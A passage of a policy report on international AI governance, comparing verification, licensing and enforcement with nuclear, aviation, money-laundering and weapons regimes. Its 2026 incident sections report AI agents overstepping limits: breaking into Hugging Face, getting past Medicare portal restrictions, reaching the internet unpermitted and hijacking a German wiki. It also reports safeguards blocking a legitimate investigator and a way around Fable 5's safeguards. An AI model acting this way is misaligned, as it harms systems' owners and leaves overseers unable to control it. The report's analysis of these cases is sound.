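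Ansari argues that the records need not be impossible to falsify. A government laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be impractical. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with an IAEA seal. A bigger worry is a secret flaw added at the factory, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

The same hardware could also let an authority switch off chips remotely, a power the IAEA does not have over reactors. Countries that import chips would have good reason to refuse this hardware, since chip-making states could then shut down their data centres.

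Monitors outside the chips could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass between a cluster and the outside world as raw evidence of what the cluster has done. Like any device at a known site, such a monitor cannot detect a cluster that its owner has not declared.

#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

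Human sources can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of evidence: one built into the chips, two from external devices, and three from whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Nuclear history gives some support to this view, since informants exposed Iran's secret programme before inspectors found it.

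Nobody knows how often an insider would speak up. A project with thousands of staff has many possible informants, but one with a few dozen loyal employees may have none. Baker and colleagues also limit their study to runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Under the threefold assumption, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would fall below that scale within about three years.

### Judging a whole country

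If inspectors can't be sure of finding every chip, they could check whether all the evidence about a country is consistent. The IAEA already does this about once a year and calls it "State evaluation". In a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec looked for AI counterparts to each of 24 tools that the agency uses for this purpose. The paper rates the counterparts on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon they could be in place.

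An open-source database gets a high rating for feasibility. The IAEA's version searches the web and adds news, scientific papers, photographs and videos twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and analysts discard irrelevant items. An AI version could collect research papers, patents, model announcements and shipping records without anyone's consent. Epoch AI already does some of this work. By September 2026, its public database of AI data centres covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing.

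Krawec gives voluntary reporting by companies a medium rating. Developers already publish the results of some safety tests and could also report incidents, outside audits and summaries of the computing they use. Krawec gives a hardware inventory a low rating because data-centre operators would have to send confidential lists of their chips, memory and networking equipment to an international body, and no international body has the power to demand them.

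State evaluation only partly avoids the counting problem. Its evidence goes beyond chips, so analysts might notice a secret project when well-known researchers stop publishing or a ministry orders unusual cooling equipment. But the IAEA compares such clues with an inventory of nuclear material that the state must declare, and Krawec considers the AI counterpart of that inventory the least feasible of the three tools. Without one, analysts would have little to check their suspicions against.

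Krawec does not consider what happens as the computing needed for a capability falls. A bomb programme must obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so nuclear analysts know what to look for. A small AI project has no step as distinctive as enrichment, and it could buy ordinary equipment and work in an ordinary office. Analysts might conclude with some confidence that a country had no secret data centre with 100,000 chips, but they could hardly be as confident that it had no secret project using 360.

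## Can agreements between states reach companies, open models and AI agents?

Treaties bind states, but private companies build almost all advanced AI. Many other people download models and alter them, and AI agents sometimes act in ways that nobody intended. Grossi worries that AI development is too diffuse for an agency like his. That worry applies more to the people who alter models than to the frontier companies, which are few and easy to locate. A government can order a frontier company to shut down a model on its servers, but the order has no effect on copies that other people keep on their own machines.

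### Counting the actors

The number of actors grows enormously between the making of AI chips and the use of finished models. In the table below, the figures for chip suppliers and developers are counts of named companies. The figures for hosts and modifiers are only guesses at the scale, because nobody keeps a register of either.

| Layer | Rough number | Where they are | What a government can do |
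|---|---|---|---|
| Key suppliers of chip-making machines, processors and memory | 5 | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Forbid sales |
| Frontier developers | 4 to 9 | United States and China | Demand tests or order a shutdown |
| Developers of strong open-weight models | About 6 | Mostly China | Stop a release before it happens |
| Companies that run models for others | Dozens, perhaps hundreds | Many countries | Make them check customers or drop a model |
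| People and firms that modify models | Tens of thousands or more | Everywhere | Prosecute those it can find |

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the frontier a company has to be. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in spring 2026. At least three other companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, had a model within five points of it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten points, and xAI and DeepSeek were within 13, which makes nine companies in all. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order means little.

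Thirteen points is about a year's progress at OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. If the trailing companies kept up that pace, an agreement that had to hold for four or five months could cover only four companies, but one that had to hold for a year would need to cover at least nine. Epoch AI lists all nine as American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some authority over it too.

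The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of strong models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also released open-weight models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141, compared with 152 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The Chinese government therefore has more direct influence than the US government over the strongest open models.

Hosts are companies that run models for customers, often models that someone else trained. Epoch AI, for example, tested some Chinese models through two American hosts, Fireworks and Together. A government could require hosts to refuse to run a dangerous model or to check who is using it, but a user with enough hardware can run the model without a host. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

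Almost anyone with technical skill can modify an open model. Treaties can do little about this beyond helping police forces cooperate, so the last good opportunity for control is the decision to publish the weights. For the strongest models, about six companies make that decision.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models shows how long a new ability stays with companies that a government can reach. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded about five months earlier, in November 2025.

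The gap looks wider in points than in months, because eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two measures can disagree because the frontier moves in jumps, so a treaty negotiator should be wary of treating "four months" as a precise figure.

A general score is also a poor guide to particular dangers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag for cyberattacks alone. The best open-weight model in it was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus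 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

The lag had shortened from the six to ten months AISI found through most of 2025. AISI put less weight on the network result because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. The findings do not apply to biology or any other field, and AISI warned that they could not be used to predict whether open models would match the latest jump by frontier models, which came in April 2026.

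That caution seems justified. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it casts doubt on any claim that the gap is steadily closing. The American testing body, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

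An open model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models are also often cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable.

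Safeguards on open models add little protection because users can remove them through retraining, and even that may not be necessary. According to The Decoder, British and American testers found that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

### What restraint at the frontier buys

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If frontier developers agree to slow down, the effect on that time depends on whether open-weight developers can advance without them.

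Suppose a closed model with a dangerous ability would appear in month 0 and an open model would match it in month 6. Then suppose the developers of closed models agree to wait three months.

| | Closed model appears | Open model matches it | Time defenders have with the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Three-month delay, open developers depend on closed ones | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
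| Three-month delay, open developers advance alone | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |

If open developers learn mainly from closed models, for example by training on their outputs, the delay postpones the danger for everyone. If they advance independently, the open model arrives on the original date, and defenders have only half as long to use the closed one first. In that case, restraint would work better if the leading developers built the model on schedule, kept it from the public and gave it to defenders first. Nobody has established how much open developers depend on closed models, but they probably depend on them in part.

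In every row of the table, the open model is still released. Preventing that would require all developers able to match the closed model to keep their own models' weights private for as long as the ability remained dangerous. The number of such developers would grow as the computing power needed to train the model fell.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three episodes in 2026 tested how far governments could reach the companies behind AI systems. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July, during an internal test of their hacking ability. A team at OpenAI had already noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff let the test continue.

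Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

Both companies are based in the United States, so American authorities clearly had jurisdiction, but they still depended on OpenAI for most of the facts. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, which a regulator would most want to examine.

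European law may not have covered the model that did most of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had used this one only for internal research. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe, it might have had to report at least that model's part in the incident.

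The case also complicates the argument against open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept its passwords and the attack data within its systems. Under a ban on strong open models, it would have had no strong model to use for the analysis unless commercial developers had found a way to let genuine investigators through.

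### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It saw internal file names and statistics that were not public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI noticed the activity in August and spent until 10 September, in its words, "validating and investigating the facts". It then used a mailbox open to the public to tell the agency that runs Medicare.

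The agency reported the incident to Australia's cyber defence centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the prime minister's office heard several days later. It had taken 84 days for any part of the Australian government to find out. Australia is partly to blame, because its systems had not detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would ask why.

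Australia has a law against breaking into computers, and the portal was Australian, so jurisdiction was again fairly clear. It was less clear whether anyone had committed a crime, because such offences usually require a person who meant to get in without permission, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". The government set up a taskforce to consider whether the company had broken the law and whether the law was suitable for AI agents.

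A duty to notify would have helped more than a new criminal offence. If OpenAI had been required to warn the affected government within, say, five days of noticing, the Australian government would have known in August. States could agree on that deadline and on an office in each country to receive the warning. Such an agreement could not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed, unless it also required companies to monitor their agents more closely.

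### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the United States showed how much power a home government has over a company. The Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

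According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed the method and said it revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

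The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return the next day.

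This is strong evidence that states can reach AI companies. One letter from a government took a commercial product away from users all over the world within hours. But foreign governments had no say in the decision, and a country that relies on American models now knows that the US government can cut it off without warning. That gives it a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad.

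### National law that reaches abroad

The EU has tried to regulate foreign developers without waiting for their home governments. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers of such models must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

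Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The threat works only while a company values the European market more than it dislikes the rules, since it could keep a model out of Europe.

The reporting rules had an early test in Germany. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later filed an incident report with the Commission. The law led an American company to account to a European regulator for its agents' behaviour, something Australia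 could not require.

However, the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay". An EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets firmer deadlines, such as five days for a cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear whether messages on an abandoned website count as such a breach. The Commission also has limited staff to check what companies send it, with just over 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

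The Act is weaker against open-weight developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations each, which is below the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and the developer must then meet the extra duties even if the model has an open licence. But a withdrawal order would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe.

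Besides the research and testing at issue in the Hugging Face case, the Act excludes military and national security uses, so it would not cover a state's most secret systems.

### Licences from the home state

A home government can reach a model earlier. It could require a licence before a company trains or uses a frontier model, on condition that the company secures the weights, allows outside testing and reports incidents promptly. These conditions could cover internal models, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. The government could also send inspectors to the company's offices, which the EU would find difficult to do in California.

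The order to Anthropic worked rather like an improvised licence. The company lost permission to serve foreigners and regained it after accepting new commitments. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would also suit a treaty better, because other states could see the conditions and check whether each company met them.

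The main weakness of licensing is that a home government may favour its own companies. Washington wants its developers to stay ahead of China's, and Beijing wants the reverse, so each has a reason to issue lenient licences. A treaty could set minimum licence conditions, which each government would enforce on its own companies. Agreements in several other fields bind firms through states in this way. Each government would still need evidence that the other was applying the conditions honestly.

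Licensing could also cover open models if it required permission to publish weights. China would have to agree, because it is home to most of the developers this would affect. Some have built their reputations on open releases, and the Chinese government promotes open-source AI in its diplomacy, so its consent would be hard to obtain.

### Voluntary pledges

Pledges are the quickest way to cover companies because they need no legislation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and an oversight committee on each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court.

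Although the accord has no legal force, it includes the four companies closest to the frontier in Epoch AI's scores. An auditor might also have noticed that OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June and did not stop the test. But the companies can abandon their promises when competition becomes fiercer, which is when the promises would matter most. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a company that expects its rivals to abandon their promises has less reason to keep its own.

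No Chinese developer signed the accord, so it leaves out the companies behind the strongest open-weight models. Similarly, an earlier voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

| | EU AI Act | Licence from the home state | White House accord |
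|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Yes | Yes | None |
| Foreign companies | If they offer models in the EU | Only through other home states | None signed |
| Models still in testing | Mostly outside the law | Can be included | Depends on the company |
| Open-weight models | Before release, if the developer fears the penalties | Before release | Leading developers absent |
| Main penalty | Fine or loss of the EU market | Loss of permission to operate | Damage to reputation |

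### Companies with few home states

People who think private actors will defeat a regime based on states can point to how little governments knew in 2026. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion before the Australian government did and chose when to disclose it to them. A nuclear inspector usually deals with a state that owns or closely supervises its plants, but under an AI treaty, a government might promise in good faith that no developer on its territory was running a dangerous test and be wrong because the developer had not told it.

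Companies might also move to a country outside the agreement. This would be hard for a frontier developer, which would need enormous data centres, a steady supply of advanced chips and hundreds of specialists willing to emigrate. The chip-making states could refuse to supply a company that moved to avoid the rules. A small developer that only fine-tunes open models could move much more easily, or stay where it is and work from home.

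The reply that frontier developers are based in only a few states is therefore largely right about hosted models. A state already has power over companies on its territory through its police, courts and export controls, so it doesn't need a treaty for that. If the United States and China agreed on a minimum standard, they could impose it on all nine developers counted earlier. An agreement between two governments is also easier to monitor than one among 190.

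But the same concentration gives each of the two governments a veto. If either prefers to race, no combination of other states can replace it, although the chip-making states could make racing more expensive. The American order to Anthropic proves that the US government can restrain a company, but it doesn't prove that it would do so to keep a promise to China.

The reply also weakens over time. Nine companies are within about a year of the frontier, and many more will eventually be able to build what only those nine can build now. The home states would have to keep admitting new members to their agreement, or it could only delay the spread of a given AI capability.

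An AI agent cannot sign an agreement, pay a fine or go to prison, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible for what it does. When the agent runs on a developer's servers, the obvious choice is the developer, or a customer who gave it illegal instructions. OpenAI could connect its models to the break-in because it had records of what they had done.

Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one. If someone had been running an open-weight model on private computers, no company would have had records of its use, and the person responsible would have had good reason to stay silent. Investigators would have had to trace the attack through rented servers and stolen accounts, perhaps in several countries, as they already do in ordinary cybercrime, where many attackers are never caught.

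## Do other international regimes fit AI better?

The international regimes for civil aviation, money laundering and chemical weapons already let governments influence airlines, banks and chemical plants in other countries through the states where these businesses operate. Only the chemical weapons regime sends international inspectors into private companies. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research without making rules. A fair comparison of all five has to cover what each regime controls, whom it binds, why states join and what happens to those who break the rules.

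### Civil aviation

In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 members. ICAO sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Governments put these standards into national law and supervise their own airlines. ICAO audits whether governments have the laws, inspectors and technical staff to do this, and publishes the results.

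The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but Trager, Harack and colleagues explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that large markets supply the pressure to comply. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's aviation authority falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. The European Union and China have related rules. Every international airline needs permission to land abroad, so its government has a strong reason to take part.

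States that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

In 2025 airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before, according to ICAO. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, although deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Trager and colleagues report a fall from 41 accidents in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Their figures come from a different database, so they are not comparable with the 85 accidents that ICAO recorded in 2025. Only part of this improvement is due to ICAO, since aircraft improved enormously and national regulators, airlines and airports do most of the daily safety work.

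The audits also show that supervision is uneven. States scored 69 per cent on average in 2025, and the average for accident investigation was only 56 per cent in ICAO's audits of 2022 to 2024. Many states have too few qualified staff or do not fix the problems they find.

The regime's best-known recent failure, however, involved one of the most experienced regulators. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the assessment to Boeing, and other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. An audit can establish that a regulator has enough inspectors, but it may not reveal that the regulator trusts an important national company too much. AI oversight could have the same problem, because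 the governments that know most about frontier models are those of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based.

### Money laundering

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later added standards against terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not a treaty, but most of the world's governments have agreed to follow them. Evaluators from other countries judge a state's laws and how well they work in practice. A state with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" if it promises to correct them, and on a "black list" if it does not cooperate.

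Grey-listing carries no official sanctions. But a foreign bank that deals with a listed country faces more checks and more risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it may reduce or drop the business. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement".

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) measures the effect by comparing money flows around the time of a listing with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. It also checks for a sudden change on the day of publication, since banks often react while an evaluation is still under way. Grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships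 they have ended.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) also found a large fall in inflows. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute those results partly to annual data, which blur the response to a listing.

Governments respond to this pressure. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) credits grey-listing with successful reforms, and Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But nobody has shown that money laundering fell as a result. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings concern financial pressure, not crime. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regime that graded governments on their laws could have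 the same problem if a government passed a strong safety law but hardly applied it.

The pressure also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In 2016 FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on the rules for identifying who owns a company, but FATF did not grey-list it. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership without putting it on either list.

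### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual models. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards in its own law and have a regulator able to enforce them. Other members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

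They sketch a version in which governments issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations. They would submit their plans in advance and have the model tested for risks.
- Any company that used enough computing for training would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and past conduct.
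- Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips, would have to refuse unlicensed projects and report customers who trained frontier models.

A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese open-weight models that probably fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the example for data centres would let some unlicensed ones train models that large. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days, and a data centre with 900 chips, which would not need a licence, could reach it in about 32. The developer would still need the other two licences, but nobody at the data centre would have a duty to report a developer who ignored the rules.

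Under the plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, national regulators would inspect their own companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from code and weights. This makes the plan easier to accept than an agency modelled on the IAEA, but it also makes the results less convincing to rivals. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to inspecting lifts, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. The plan would also let an international organisation inspect companies for any government that asked. Small countries might welcome this service, but the United States and China, whose companies most need an outside check, would be the least likely to use it.

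States normally have to decide to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the burden to others. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country could get a certificate only if its own law already contained the trade restrictions. Punishment would then follow automatically unless governments agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others that found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to work.

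They also think the restrictions could be legal under world trade rules, which allow exceptions for safety and national security. Enforcing them would be harder. Airport officials can tell which country an airliner comes from, but customs officers cannot tell which model was used to write a program or design a machine. Trager and colleagues point to the forestry industry, where auditors follow certified wood through every stage of the supply chain because it looks the same as any other wood. But a software company could more easily hide which model it had used.

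The proposal leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore exempt a project from the standards by moving it to the defence ministry.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and regulates the substances states could use to make them. It groups these substances by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Nerve agents such as sarin face the strictest limits. Phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, faces looser ones. Companies report to their governments, which report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors also visit private plants.

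Chemical companies had secrets to protect, much as AI developers do now. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", which lets a company cover equipment or log off computers during certain inspections, as long as the inspectors can still do their work. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so American manufacturers risked losing sales if the United States stayed out, and they supported ratification. Members gain assurance that their rivals are disarming too, as well as training and help with peaceful chemistry.

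In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. With that, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had verified the destruction.

Undeclared weapons have been a much harder problem. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW's members suspended some of its rights and, in November 2023, recommended that states stop supplying it with certain chemicals and related equipment, but the recommendation was not binding. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that under the convention any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.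 Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might be wrong, face a challenge in return or have to reveal its intelligence.

An AI agreement could borrow two things from the Chemical Weapons Convention: managed access and the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The convention's lists of substances would be harder to copy, because a chemist can identify sarin by its formula, but testers have to discover what an AI model can do and may miss something.

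### Why the biological weapons talks collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Joining requires little of a state, and each of the 187 members gets the same promise from the others. They have agreed to report every year on topics such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine production, but in most years fewer than half have done so. A unit of three full-time staff handles the reports. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

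The convention's clearest measurable success is the size of its membership, but this is little evidence of its effect, because nobody can count the weapons that states decided not to build. Its worst failure was Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for use in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the convention. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

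In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study whether inspectors could verify compliance. A separate group began negotiating a protocol in 1995. (Wasil and colleagues mistakenly credit VEREX with the protocol.) Under the draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and plants, received visits there and accepted investigations of suspected violations. The group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

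The American government thought the protocol would not catch cheats. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The government also feared that visits would expose the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and of American research on biological defence. These objections called for opposite changes, because inspectors would have needed more access to find hidden weapons work and less to protect secrets.

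Biological weapons production is harder to detect than nerve agent production. A weapons maker can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, using the same kind of equipment as a vaccine plant, and then sterilise everything. Making nerve agents on a military scale takes large amounts of identifiable ingredients. Training a frontier model is more like making nerve agents because it requires a large, expensive site, but once someone has copied the weights, the problem looks more like detecting biological weapons.

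AI negotiators could face the American objections of 2001 again when they decide how much of a developer's code and weights inspectors may see.

### How much do the case studies prove?

Wasil and colleagues compared the chemical and biological weapons conventions with the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. They looked at each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and handling of violations. Their main conclusion is that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

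The contrast between the chemical and biological conventions supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it first appears. The biological convention had no inspectors, and Biopreparat went undetected. But IAEA inspectors also missed a large secret programme in Iraq, and inspectors who visited only declared sites might have missed much of Biopreparat too. Syria shows that detection may achieve little if other governments will not act on it. The five cases also cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of the technology, because states may accept inspectors mainly where the technology is easier to inspect.

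Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement update its lists of controlled goods by consensus. Russia has blocked some updates since it invaded Ukraine, and the other members cannot expel it, so several have imposed new controls outside the arrangement. If an AI body needed unanimity to change its tests, a single member could block changes in the same way.

### Climate science and four possible AI institutions

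The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it leaves regulation to others. Its member governments nominate experts, who assess published research and write a report. Governments then approve the summary line by line, but any changes must be consistent with the full report. States join because they get a say in the summary and take on no duty to cut emissions.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. The process has also let serious errors through. A 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific basis, and the IPCC did not admit the mistake until January 2010.

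Ho and colleagues considered which jobs an international AI body might do and grouped them into four possible institutions.

| Proposed institution | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | IPCC | Little settled research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Slow rule-making; getting states to join |
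| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN | Access to models; drawing experts away from companies |

The first, a commission, would do roughly what the UN's scientific panel now does. Ho and colleagues doubted that it could easily repeat the IPCC's success. Climate scientists had a large body of research that helped them resist political pressure, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI and experts disagreed about the most serious ones. Representing more countries might also make it harder for the commission to reach agreement.

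The Collaborative could make the other institutions more attractive by offering their members access to advanced AI. It could also give powerful models to experts who repair weaknesses in software, though these models would probably help attackers too. States could create some of the four institutions without the others, so those that could not agree on standards could still fund safety research.

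### Open weights

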